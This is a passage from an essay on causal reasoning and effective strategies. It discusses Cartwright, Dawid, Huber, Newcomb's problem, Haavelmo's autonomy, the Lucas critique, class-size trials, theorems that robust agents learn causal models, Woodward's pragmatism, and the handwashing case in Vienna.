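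The arithmetic is identical in the two cases, so the difference must come from what people already know about causes. Applying to a department with many more applicants than places tends to get people rejected, while being a poor skater does not, as far as anyone knows. Cartwright adds that if partitions by irrelevant factors counted, almost any true causal law would fail, because someone could usually find a third variable with the right correlations to reverse the association.

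Cartwright argues that misleading correlations can pass any statistical test that people are willing to require, and can persist over time and in new random samples. This is her reply to the objection that the skating figures must be a fluke, since irrelevant factors are uncorrelated in the long run with the things that matter and holding them fixed changes nothing. The principle behind the factorisation of a causal model gives this objection some support, because it implies that a variable with no direct or indirect causal connection to sex or admission is uncorrelated with both. But the principle links correlations to arrows, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the skating figures is relying on a causal assumption. A variable can also be correlated with the goal without affecting it, as a barometer reading is with storms.

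The Berkeley example may conflict with Cartwright's own rule. She excludes from the K_j any factor on the causal chain from the strategy to the goal, for the same reason that a doctor should not adjust for blood pressure when a drug works by lowering it. The usual explanation of the Berkeley figures is that influences earlier in women's education led them to choose different fields from men. If so, the choice of department lies on a causal chain from sex to admission, and her rule would exclude it.

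The department figures can still be used to answer the narrower question of whether the people deciding on admissions treated men and women differently. A dean considering whether to retrain them needs the 39% and 43%. Someone who wants to know how much being a woman lowered a person's chances by every route, including the choice of field, should not hold the department fixed. Choosing between these calculations takes more causal knowledge than Cartwright's discussion of the case suggests.

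### Cartwright's second thoughts

Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, still accepted her old conclusion but called the argument for it "badly flawed". She located the mistake in the third premise. Comparing like with like is a good way to test whether S causes G, because it holds the other causes of G fixed. But when people introduce S to get G, they usually change other causes of G too, and they may change the probabilities in the formula.

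When Cartwright married the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, he was about to retire from Oxford, and Stanford had offered him a job. She worried that he did not really want to leave, but he assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he reasoned correctly. He would get the policy by becoming a professor in California, away from the unhealthy air of the Thames Valley, so the correlation between having a policy and living longer would hold for him.

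In Woodward's terms, Hampshire's purchase would not have been an intervention, because it came with something else that affected his health by another route. The case shows that a correlation between two effects of a common cause can support a good prediction about an action. But Hampshire could trust the correlation only because he knew how he would come to have the policy and what else would change with it. A retired Oxford don who bought the same policy by post would have had no reason to expect a longer life. Cartwright's correction therefore counts against her formula as a general guide to action, but it does not show that we can do without causal knowledge.

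### From needing causal laws to their being real

The 1979 argument has two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is that people need causal knowledge to tell good strategies from bad ones. The other is about what the world contains: "The objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws."

The Berkeley and skating figures support Cartwright's claim that whether a strategy works depends on which factors are causal. Her first premise is that whether a strategy works, such as using oil to stop malaria, does not depend on what anyone thinks. She concludes that which factors are causal does not depend on what anyone thinks either.

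This step is reasonable if "causal law" means only whatever makes some strategies work. Cartwright meant something stronger, since she held that causal laws are irreducible. Anyone who gathers wild mushrooms, for example, needs to know which ones are poisonous, and the answer is a matter of fact. But being poisonous reduces to the chemistry of the mushroom and the workings of the body, so it is not a basic feature of the world. Causal laws might likewise reduce to something else, even if nobody who acts can do without them.

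Cartwright had two reasons for thinking that causal laws cannot be reduced to laws of association. First, philosophers such as Patrick Suppes and Wesley Salmon, and several social scientists, had tried and failed to define causes by probabilities. Second, her own rule connecting causes with probabilities uses the word "cause" on both sides: C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation in which all the other causes of E are held fixed. Some sets of probabilities are compatible with only one set of causal laws, but in general several will fit, so two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in their causal laws.

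She expected Humeans to find this unsatisfactory. Humeans in this sense hold that the world is fundamentally a pattern of particular events with no necessary connections between them, and that laws and probabilities summarise the pattern. A Humean can accept that correlations among a few variables, such as sex, department and admission, do not determine the causal laws. The whole pattern of events also includes every occasion on which somebody actually set one of the variables, and everything that happened in between.

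Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, defends a Humean view of probability against Cartwright's argument, partly by using her later idea of a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts that together produce regular behaviour. He argues that such machines, or mechanisms as Stuart Glennan defines them, make better sense of effective strategies than causal laws do. For this purpose, at least, he sees no need for causal laws, causal relations between particular events, or capacities as basic ingredients of the world.

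His proposal fits the malaria case well. Mosquitoes carry the disease, and their larvae live in still water and breathe at the surface, so a film of oil cuts them off from the air. Blankets play no part in this arrangement, so burying them does nothing to prevent malaria. A person who understands the arrangement can tell the effective strategy from the useless one without a separate law that oil prevents malaria.

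But words such as "carry" and "cut off" are also causal. A Humean has to explain the behaviour of each part by regularities among smaller parts, and continue until no causal words remain. Cartwright thinks this cannot succeed, because in her view the parts of a nomological machine have powers, and facts about powers are not facts about regular succession. Replacing causal laws with mechanisms therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is now about the parts of the mechanism.

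In *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (2007), Hoefer takes objective probabilities to depend on the totality of actual events, but says that this does not commit anyone to a Humean view of laws or causation. In *Chance in the World* (2019), he rejects the idea that a cause is whatever raises the objective probability of its effect. The strongest general link he accepts between causation and probability is, roughly, that someone who learns that a cause of an event has been put into action should be at least as confident as before that the event will happen. This rule describes how to use causal knowledge in prediction, and leaves open what causes are.

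Cartwright's argument therefore supports the claim that we need causal knowledge better than it supports the claim that there are irreducible causal laws. A Humean can accept all four of her premises if "correlations" in the fourth means correlations among the recorded variables, not the whole pattern of events.

### Whether better predictions would be enough

Some people even doubt that causal knowledge is necessary. They suggest that a model that predicted everything from everything else would already contain every conditional probability anyone could need. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Not Stats Chat, discusses this suggestion from social media and finds it partly right. With enough data, such a model does contain the information needed to calculate the effect of a treatment. But it also contains many other numbers, and a person has to know which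 of them is the effect. The simple difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people is usually not the effect, and the difference after adjusting for everything on record generally isn't either.

The post describes a researcher who wanted to estimate how perfluoroalkyl compounds, a group of industrial chemicals, affect heart disease. In this real case, the researcher adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. The chemicals could plausibly cause harm through any of these four, so adjusting for them could remove much of the effect the researcher was looking for.

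An older rule of thumb was to adjust for variables that are correlated with the treatment and are not on the pathway from treatment to outcome. The blog's author learned this rule before the modern theory was widely taught and thinks it works well. However, it fails for a pattern called the M graph. Suppose one unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and a variable X, and another affects both X and the outcome. X meets the rule's conditions, but it is a common effect of the two unmeasured factors, so adjusting for it creates a correlation between treatment and outcome that is not due to the treatment's effect. Good practical examples are hard to find, according to the post, so this failure may matter less than the chemical researcher's mistake.

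Models with opposite causal arrows can predict Y equally well, so predictive accuracy does not help in choosing between them. Predicting what an intervention would do therefore requires additional assumptions, as *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) points out.

### Dawid's regime indicator

The statistician Philip Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, states the additional assumptions in the language of conditional probability. He considers a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. Suppose this person has records of other people who took aspirin, or did not, as they pleased. Let T be whether someone takes aspirin and Y how long the headache lasts. Dawid adds a variable F, the regime indicator, which marks the circumstances in which T gets its value:

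- F = 1: someone intervenes so that the person takes aspirin.
- F = 0: someone intervenes so that the person does not.
- F = ∅: nobody intervenes, and T takes whatever value it would have taken anyway.

The records all come from F = ∅, but the decision is between F = 1 and F = 0. The records are directly relevant if Y is independent of F given T, meaning that among people who take aspirin, headaches last equally long whether somebody intervened or people chose for themselves, and the same holds among people who take none. Dawid warns that this assumption is often hard to justify. It would be false here if people took aspirin mainly for bad headaches, since those might last longer anyway.

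The indicator also handles such a confounder. Let Z be how bad the headache is at the start, and make two assumptions. Z has the same distribution whatever the value of F, and Y is independent of F given both T and Z. Then, for t = 0 or 1:

P(y | F = t) = sum over z of P(y | T = t, z, F = t) × P(z | F = t)

= sum over z of P(y | T = t, z, F = ∅) × P(z | F = ∅)

The first line is ordinary probability. The second replaces each factor with one from the records, using one assumption per replacement. This gives the adjustment formula again without mentioning causes.

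The derivation also shows that Cartwright's condition is stronger than necessary. She required the K_j to include every causal factor for the goal. Dawid needs only a set of variables for which the two assumptions hold, and this set can omit causes of the outcome that are unrelated to who takes the treatment. In the kidney stone case, an analyst doesn't need to know everything that helps patients recover.

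Dawid's method does not reduce causal knowledge to correlations, though. The indicator F is not a random variable and has no probability distribution, so its relation to Y is not a correlation. The method still makes a thin causal assumption, that certain probabilities are the same whether or not somebody intervenes. An analyst cannot check assumptions of this kind against records that all come from F = ∅. Dawid regards them as the entire causal content of his models, and he takes the idea of manipulating something from outside as an undefined starting point, which he admits is philosophically contentious.

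### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues that an interventional prediction is a conditional probability, provided that people condition on all their evidence. Someone who walks past a gas grill and sees a low flame learns that the flame is low, while someone who lowers the flame also learns that somebody has made it low. Conditioning on the flame being low gives the observational prediction, and Huber holds that conditioning also on somebody having made it low gives the interventional prediction.

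To put this into a formula, Huber uses the exogenous variables, the ones whose values come from outside the model. After an intervention on X, the outside circumstances are the same as before, whatever they were. So he conditions on the value of X and on all the exogenous variables together, written u, and averages over u with the probabilities it had before the intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over u of P(y | x, u) × P(u)

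The usual way to predict the effect of intervening on X is to condition on the direct causes of X, which differ from one causal model to another. Huber's formula has the same form whatever arrows the model contains. He concludes that people can infer the effects of interventions without assuming any particular causal model, once they have sorted the variables into exogenous ones and the rest.

The formula is correct for the models Huber considers, but it is hard to use because the exogenous variables in these models fix the values of all the others. On the grill, if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and someone has pressed the igniter, the flame is always 3. A cook who plans to override the burner and set the flame to 1 needs the probability of well-done meat given a flame of 1 in those same circumstances. No ordinary record contains such a case, so the cook can't look up this probability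 and has to get it from the equation that relates the meat to the flame. Huber acknowledges that some of these conditional probabilities may be undefined, and notes that one can then consult the causal model.

His sorting of the variables is also a causal judgment, because it requires knowing which variables in the system respond to others. The claim that intervening is a kind of conditioning may well describe the probabilities correctly, but it does not give someone who has only correlations a way to find those probabilities.

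### Acts as evidence

Evidential decision theorists, who follow Richard Jeffrey, hold that people should weigh each possible outcome of an act by its probability given that they perform the act. Causal decision theorists say people should weigh it by how likely the act is to bring it about. Huber concludes that if intervening is a kind of conditioning, at least one version of causal decision theory is the special case of the evidential theory in which people know that they bring about the act themselves.

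It seems that an evidential decision theorist should buy the TIAA policy in order to live longer, but she can reply that Cartwright ought to use everything she knows, including what she knows about her job and habits. In the invented figures, 60% of people with healthy habits reach 85 with or without the policy, so for someone who knows she has healthy habits, buying it is no further evidence that she will live long. This reply makes no causal assumptions, but it works only if Cartwright knows about whatever links the policy to long life. Knowing more does not always help either, because in the M graph true information about X creates a misleading correlation.

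Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. A person may take only a closed box, or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Suppose that its predictions are right 90% of the time. Using probabilities conditional on each choice, the expected value of taking only the closed box is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while the expected value of taking both is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. On the usual picture, the person's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice, much as rain causes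 both umbrella use and traffic jams.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that the two sides agree about rational choice and differ only over whether the person's act counts as an intervention. If the act is an intervention, it doesn't depend on the person's disposition, so the choice is no evidence about the box. Schwarz raises three objections in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. One is that an intervention may be impossible. If a person's disposition completely determines the choice, nothing from outside can change it, yet the person still has a decision to make.

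The available interventions may also be of the wrong kind. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make a person take one box. They break the link between the choice and the person's disposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But the person does not control them, and it would be odd to base a choice on what they would be evidence for.

The remaining objection, which Schwarz takes from the philosopher Reuben Stern, is that a misleading correlation can return even when the act is an intervention. Suppose someone is certain that an intervention has no effect on some good outcome, but has two hypotheses about how likely the intervention and the outcome are. On one hypothesis, each has a probability of 0.9, and on the other, each has a probability of 0.1. They are independent on either hypothesis. If the person thinks the hypotheses equally likely,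 the outcome has a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on the intervention makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, which raises the probability of the outcome to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone who used this figure would perform the act to get an outcome that it does not affect.

Stern's remedy is to evaluate the act separately under each causal hypothesis, then average the results using the probabilities the hypotheses had before the act. In the example this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the act makes no difference. Schwarz argues that decision theorists who average this way no longer need the notion of an intervention. The method is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already proposed, and Cartwright observed in 1979 that her formula has the same structure as one by Skyrms. Schwarz still needs causal models, because they are the hypotheses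 he averages over. An evidential decision theorist can refuse to average this way, but must then rely on self-knowledge, which may not include the disposition or gene that links the act to the outcome.

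## Whether a relationship survives being acted on

Every method for predicting the effect of an action assumes that some relationship will still hold after someone acts. In the kidney stone case, the analyst assumes that open surgery's success rate for each size of stone stays the same when surgeons change how they choose patients for it. A relationship is called invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change one of its variables. Without invariance, people cannot use records of the past to predict what their actions will bring about. The correlation between umbrellas and traffic jams is not invariant, because it disappears when someone interferes with the umbrellas. Many other relationships hold under some changes but not others, so invariance is a matter of degree.

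### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road. By pressing the throttle to different depths and recording the top speed each time, the driver could find a relation accurate enough to drive the car at any chosen speed. Haavelmo would not have advised measuring this relation as a way to understand cars, because it doesn't explain how the car works inside and may fail as soon as a working part changes. The relation also depends on the road, since the same throttle gives a lower speed uphill.

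Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and heat have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe how some parts of the car behave whatever happens in the others. To define autonomy precisely, he considered all the structures that might describe reality in any situation that could practically arise. A relation has more autonomy if it holds in a larger share of those structures. If a driver might meet ten equally important sets of conditions, and the throttle relation holds in two of them while the law linking force to acceleration holds in all ten, the law is more autonomous.

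The throttle relation is still causal. On the test road, pressing the pedal changes the speed, so the relation is invariant under interventions on the pedal. Because the relation has low autonomy, this invariance lasts only while many other things stay the same.

Relations derived by combining others are especially fragile. The earlier equations Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V combine to give Z = 7X plus background factors, where the 7 is 1 + 3 × 2. If Y's response to X changes from 2 to 1, the 7 becomes a 4, but Z = X + 3Y + V still holds. Haavelmo noted that a combined relation is never more autonomous than the ones it comes from, and usually less so. He also thought that logic could not show which equations were the original ones. Finding them, which he called an art, takes factual knowledge of the world.

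A relation can also hold in every record because nothing has disturbed it yet. Haavelmo therefore distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns changes that could happen, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. He thought economists could draw these distinctions without understanding cause and effect "in any metaphysical sense", since by those words they meant only that people and firms make their decisions within conditions they have to take as given.

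### The Lucas critique

Another reason economic relations are fragile is that the people they describe react to policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas used this fact to criticize how economists of his day predicted the effects of government policies.

In an invented economy, unemployment follows this equation, with every figure in per cent:

Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

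One common explanation for why unemployment falls when inflation rises is that prices have risen faster than workers expected when they agreed their pay, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Suppose that for years everyone has expected 2% inflation, while actual inflation has varied between 1% and 4%. An economist plots the records, finds that they fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and tells the government that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%.

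At first, raising inflation from 2% to 6% lowers unemployment below 5%. But if the government keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. If the government then cuts inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

| Expected inflation | Unemployment at 2% inflation | Unemployment at 6% inflation | Line in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
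| 2% | 5% | 3% | 6 − 0.5 × inflation |
| 4% | 6% | 4% | 7 − 0.5 × inflation |
| 6% | 7% | 5% | 8 − 0.5 × inflation |

The economist estimated the line correctly for the period the records cover, so better statistics would not have helped. Lucas stressed that the problem was the difference between the true relations before and after a change of policy. The equations in economists' models summarise how people decide what to buy, whom to hire and what pay to accept. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which a new policy gives them reason to change.

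Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well. Forecasters routinely raised or lowered the constant in an equation when its recent predictions had all been too low or all too high. Suppose that inflation stays at 6% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 4% to 6% over three years, and that unemployment is then 3%, 4% and 5%. A forecaster who adjusts the constant each year by the last error predicts 3%, 3% and 4%, and is never wrong by more than one point. The forecaster's original line, used to predict the policy's lasting effect, is wrong by two points. So success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate policies.

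In Woodward's terms, the government's policy is not an intervention on inflation, because it also changes expected inflation, which is another cause of unemployment. The equation that includes expected inflation still holds after the policy changes, unlike the fitted line, which omits it. But even that equation may fail. If high inflation leads workers to renegotiate their pay more often, the 0.5 might shrink, and an economist would need a more basic account of how they bargain. Haavelmo allowed for this, since he thought any system of relations might follow from a more autonomous one. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, doubted that such shifts explained much of the rise in both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s.

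### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

A well-run trial can find a real effect that a later policy fails to reproduce. The economist Jonah Rockoff calls Project STAR, which began in Tennessee in 1985, the largest experiment on class size ever conducted. It started with 79 schools, 328 classes and about 6,500 kindergarten pupils. The researchers randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25, some with a teacher's aide. Pupils were supposed to stay in the same type of class until the end of third grade.

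In *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, the economist Alan Krueger analysed the results for the 11,600 pupils who took part over the four years. Pupils in small classes scored about four percentile points higher on standardised tests after their first year, and their lead grew by about one point in each later year. The trial departed from its design. The organisers reshuffled pupils between the two kinds of regular class at the end of kindergarten, about 10% of pupils changed class type in second and third grade, and many left the study. Krueger checked the effect of these departures with several statistical methods, and the advantage of small classes remained.

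Economists disagreed about what to conclude from this. Krueger estimated in *Economic considerations and class size* (2003) that cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 would return around 6% a year on the money spent. He also showed that summaries of the wider research depend on how they weight the studies. Higher school spending is associated with better results if every study counts equally, but not if studies count in proportion to the number of estimates they contain. Eric Hanushek objected in *Evidence, Politics, and the Class Size Debate* (2000) that Krueger's weights favoured poor and biased estimates. He agreed that smaller classes help some groups of pupils, in some subjects and with some teachers, but thought the Tennessee trial gave little support for reducing class sizes everywhere.

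*Class size and student outcomes* (Chingos 2012) reports that at least 24 American states have required or encouraged smaller classes, and that California allocated more than $1 billion a year to them. California reduced class sizes across the whole state within a short time. Cartwright writes that reading scores did not rise as hoped, because the state had too few qualified teachers and classrooms, and the most disadvantaged schools generally got the worst teachers.

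The policy cut classes from about 30 pupils to 20, rather than halving them as she describes. A school with 300 pupils in these grades therefore went from ten classes to fifteen and needed five new teachers, where halving would have required ten. Suppose the smaller classes add four points to every pupil's score, as in the first year in Tennessee, but the new teachers are so inexperienced that their pupils lose twelve. A third of the pupils have a new teacher, so the average loss is also four points, and the policy leaves the average score unchanged even though smaller classes help pupils as much as the trial found.

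It is hard to know whether this happened. California reduced class sizes nearly everywhere at once, which left few comparable pupils in large classes, so researchers can't easily tell what scores would have been without the policy. The teacher shortage is a good explanation of why the Tennessee result might not carry over, but the figures do not prove that the benefit was zero.

### Finding causes and using them

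In *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright and Efstathiou argue that philosophers have good theories of how to find causes and good theories of how to use them, but no account of how the two connect. Woodward, for instance, requires the relation between a cause and its effect to be invariant. Cartwright has proved that, given some plausible axioms about causal laws, a relation that follows from a set of causal laws passes this test only if it is itself one of those laws. The test is therefore a reliable way to find causes, but it doesn't guarantee that the relation will last once people act on it.

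Cartwright and Efstathiou take an example from John Stuart Mill, who opposed the view that being a woman makes a person bad at leadership. They suppose that such a relation might have held for centuries, through many changes in the other causes of leadership, and so have passed the test. It would still have broken down once girls received the upbringing and education of middle-class boys, because it depended on a social arrangement that nobody had varied. A government that relied on it to predict the effects of educating women would have been badly wrong.

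Randomised trials have the same problem. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), Cartwright distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. A perfect randomised trial establishes that the treatment caused the outcome in some of the participants. It is hard to follow the usual advice to apply the result to similar people in similar places. Researchers run trials because they don't know all the important factors, so they are badly placed to judge which places are similar.

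Cartwright says people need to know three more things to apply a result in a new setting. The treatment must have a stable capacity to promote the outcome, meaning that across a wide range of circumstances there is more of the outcome with the treatment than without it. The new setting must contain every factor the treatment needs to work, and nothing strong enough to overwhelm the treatment. A magnet reliably attracts metal, but it won't lift a wooden block or a piece of metal that is too heavy. In California, the missing factors were qualified teachers and classrooms. No one could have learned from the trial that the state lacked them, but someone who had asked why small classes help, and what a school needs for them to help, might have foreseen the problem.

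Knowing that a treatment has a capacity requires some general understanding of why it does, and there is no agreed method for establishing this, even in physics. Such understanding is therefore hard to get in education, where people disagree about why small classes help at all. It is sometimes unnecessary if the trial participants are a representative sample of the people the policy will affect, but Cartwright thinks such cases are rare.

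She also doubts that invariance gives causal laws any special standing. Pilots steer an aircraft by keeping a needle centred on a dial. The needle does not turn the aircraft, but the steering mechanism ensures that pilots can move the needle only by adjusting something that also changes the aircraft's direction. The correlation between needle and direction therefore holds when pilots act on it, and is as useful to them as a causal law would be, much as the correlation between insurance and long life was useful to Hampshire. She concludes that any claim that stays true when people act is good enough for predicting the effects of their actions.

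Like Hampshire, though, the pilot can trust the correlation only because of how the change comes about. The correlation would fail if someone opened the instrument and pushed the needle with a finger. Cartwright herself says invariance is hard to recognise beforehand, and advises studying the arrangement that produces it.

### What a robust agent must have learned

The pilot needs no causal model because the instrument never changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under enough changes must have learned a causal model. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to get some outcome, such as a doctor or a computer program.

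The proof relies on the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another, which the umbrella diary can illustrate. Suppose a commuter scores a point for leaving early on a day with a traffic jam, or at the usual time on a day without one. The commuter learns that with probability q somebody will make it rain, and that otherwise the police will keep the roads clear. The probability of a jam is 0.8 if it rains and zero if the police act, so it is 0.8q overall. Leaving early is the best choice when this exceeds 0.5, so a perfect commuter switches at q = 0.625. An observer who sees only the switch can recover the 0.8 by dividing 0.5 by 0.625.

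The same method can show that one variable has no arrow to another. Suppose that with probability q somebody forces the neighbour to carry the umbrella, and otherwise somebody blocks the road, which makes a jam certain. The probability of a jam is then 0.32q + (1 − q), and the commuter stops leaving early when q reaches about 0.735. The commuter stops at the same q if somebody instead forces the neighbour to leave the umbrella at home. The observer can conclude that the umbrella doesn't affect the traffic, which the diary's correlations alone could not establish.

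Richens and Everitt generalise this method to any number of variables. They consider local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or alter its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, and random mixtures of these. If an agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its payoff, and all their probabilities. If its payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model, which may lack weak arrows. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good choices under all these interventions.

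The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's action does not affect any variable that in turn affects its payoff. Leaving early does not cause jams.
- The best choice depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some changes call for a different action.
- Someone tells the agent which change has happened.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might alter how widely another varies without altering its average, and so never affect the average payoff.

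Ceriscioli and Mohan later removed the restriction on the agent's action. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), they proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging environment. If it succeeds at goals with many steps, one can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned these probabilities. An agent can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt to changes in the environment.

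Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtained similar results for agents that do well only on average and sometimes choose at random. Their choices reveal the probabilities of what follows each action, but generally not what would have happened on one particular occasion had they acted differently. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, dropped the assumption that someone tells the agent which environment it is in. When two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them, though this need not amount to a full model of either.

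The Alignment Forum post *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading. The theorem shows that an observer who can see the agent's choice under every change could reconstruct a causal model from those choices, but not that the agent contains such a model or consults it when choosing. The post also objects that real agents find out about changes through their senses, which are part of the world that changes, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about them from outside that world.

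The theorem also requires success under every mixture of interventions, which is far more than people achieve. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error. To judge them well, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. But no doctor copes with every possible change, so the theorem does not imply that a good doctor has the whole causal graph right. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the graph. For example, a driver who stays on flat, dry roads can manage with the throttle relation.

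The theorem assumes that a causal model describes the environment, so it cannot be evidence that the world has causal structure. But it does limit the claim that a causal model may be useful even if its arrows are wrong. In such an environment, a model with wrong arrows will lead to bad choices under some intervention, unless the error makes no difference to the payoff. The model can be useful for the changes its users have met so far, as the economist's line was while people expected 2% inflation, but not for all the changes they might make.

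## Using causal models without a theory of causation

An agent has to learn which way the causal arrows point to cope with many different changes, but it does not follow that anyone needs to know what an arrow ultimately stands for. A doctor would calculate P(y | do(x)) in the same way whether an arrow from a drug to blood pressure stood for a regularity, a power of the drug or a relation between universals.

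In *A Functional Account of Causation* (2014), the text of a 2012 talk, Woodward proposes understanding causal thinking through the goals it serves. In the subtitle, he calls usefulness "the only standard that matters", as opposed to metaphysics or agreement with people's intuitive judgments. He meant the talk to be provocative and left out many qualifications. He also defends interventionism in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (2015), where he presents it as a contribution to methodology, which concerns how people ought to investigate and reason, and not as a theory of what causation is.

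In premise form, this pragmatic defence of causal models is:

1. The aim of causal reasoning is to find relationships that people can use to control what happens.
2. A method of causal reasoning is good to the extent that it serves this aim.
3. Trials can show how well a method serves this aim.
4. The rival theories of causation do not disagree about what the trials show.
5. So people can have good grounds for using a method without choosing among the theories.

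The methods in question include randomising patients, adjusting for confounders and calculating with do(X = x).

### Whether control is the only aim

A thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Hall supports the emphasis on control. Philosophers usually reject a theory of causation by finding a case it gets wrong. For example, one theory counts an earlier event as a cause of a later one if the earlier event, together with the laws of nature and some facts about the circumstances, guarantees the later one, and those laws and facts alone do not. This theory makes a falling barometer reading a cause of storms, so philosophers reject it. In a review of Woodward's 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face*, Hall (2024) asks what would be wrong with a community that had exactly this concept of causation.

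Hall argues that people who did not distinguish causes from mere correlates would be bad at controlling their surroundings. They might, for example, spend money on holding barometer needles up to keep storms away. This explains why people bother to make the distinction. Insisting that such people aren't really thinking about causation doesn't explain this, because it only appeals to the meaning of the word "cause".

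People use causal claims for more than control, and Woodward does not claim otherwise. *Causation, from a human point of view* (Manola and Psillos 2023), a review of his book, quotes him as saying that causal thinking serves "various goals and purposes". Someone deciding what to do reasons forward from a possible cause to its effects. Woodward suggests that one purpose of reasoning backward from an effect, as when investigating a death, is to find what to hold responsible.

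People's causal judgments also vary with how they think about an event. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people who thought about its purpose mostly considered whether the outcome depended on the supposed cause. Those who thought about its mechanism also considered whether something physical connected the two. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, relates this difference to the functions that causal judgments serve.

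When a major and a sergeant give a corporal the same order to advance, whether it matters which order was the cause depends on our purpose. Someone who only wants the corporal to advance doesn't need to know, but a military court might care a great deal.

The pragmatic defence still works if its first premise is only that control is one aim of causal reasoning. Its conclusion then covers methods for predicting the effects of actions, but not methods for assigning responsibility. A court deciding whether a gardener's failure to water a plant caused its death may need a view on whether omissions can be causes, and no experiment will provide one. So the claim that judges cannot ignore the conceptual debate may be right, even if doctors can ignore it.

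### Where the standard comes from

Judging a method by how well it serves its aim is ordinary means-ends reasoning, like judging a knife by how well it cuts. Manola and Psillos see a difficulty in how Woodward arrives at more specific standards, such as the rule that people should look for invariant relationships. He takes them partly from psychologists' findings about how people reason, and it is hard to see how standards drawn from people's behaviour could show that people reason badly.

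Woodward grants that a pattern of reasoning can be common without being correct. Manola and Psillos think this doesn't defeat his account, because whether the reasoning achieves a goal is a separate test. For example, many people would choose the keyhole operation after reading the raw percentages for kidney stones. If the adjusted figures are right, more of their patients will still have stones three months later than with the other operation.

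The standard of invariance depends on what reasoners are like. Woodward imagines Larry, a being who knows the exact causal structure of the world and how everything in it follows from first principles. Larry would not need to ask how invariant a relationship is, because he could work out every case directly. People start with relationships that hold in a few places and sometimes learn to extend them. Exceptionless laws, if people find them at all, are an extreme case of this process. Invariance is therefore useful for limited beings to look for, whether or not it is part of what causation is.

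### What a trial can check

Researchers check a causal method by using it to predict the effect of an action, carrying out the action, and comparing the result with the prediction. The kidney stone model predicts that open surgery would succeed in about 83% of cases if every patient had it. A hospital could test this by assigning patients to treatments at random and counting the successes among those who had open surgery.

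Interpreting a randomised trial also requires causal assumptions, so a sceptic could object that the check is circular. But these assumptions are much weaker than the assumption that stone size was the only confounder, so the trial can still expose a mistake in the model. It cannot convince someone who doubts every causal assumption.

The check also relies on induction, which means inferring what will happen next from what has happened so far. A method that has predicted well in a hundred trials might fail in the next. But all reasoning from experience has this problem, so it is no special reason to distrust causal models.

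Two medical cases show what such checks can achieve when doctors do not know the mechanism.

### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one that trained medical students and one that trained midwives. In 1846, 459 of the 4,010 patients in the students' clinic died (11.4%), compared with 105 of 3,754 in the midwives' clinic (2.8%). Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, caused many of these deaths. In *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (translated by K. Codell Carter, 1983), the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis wrote that over six years the students' clinic had on average lost three times as many of its patients as the midwives' clinic.

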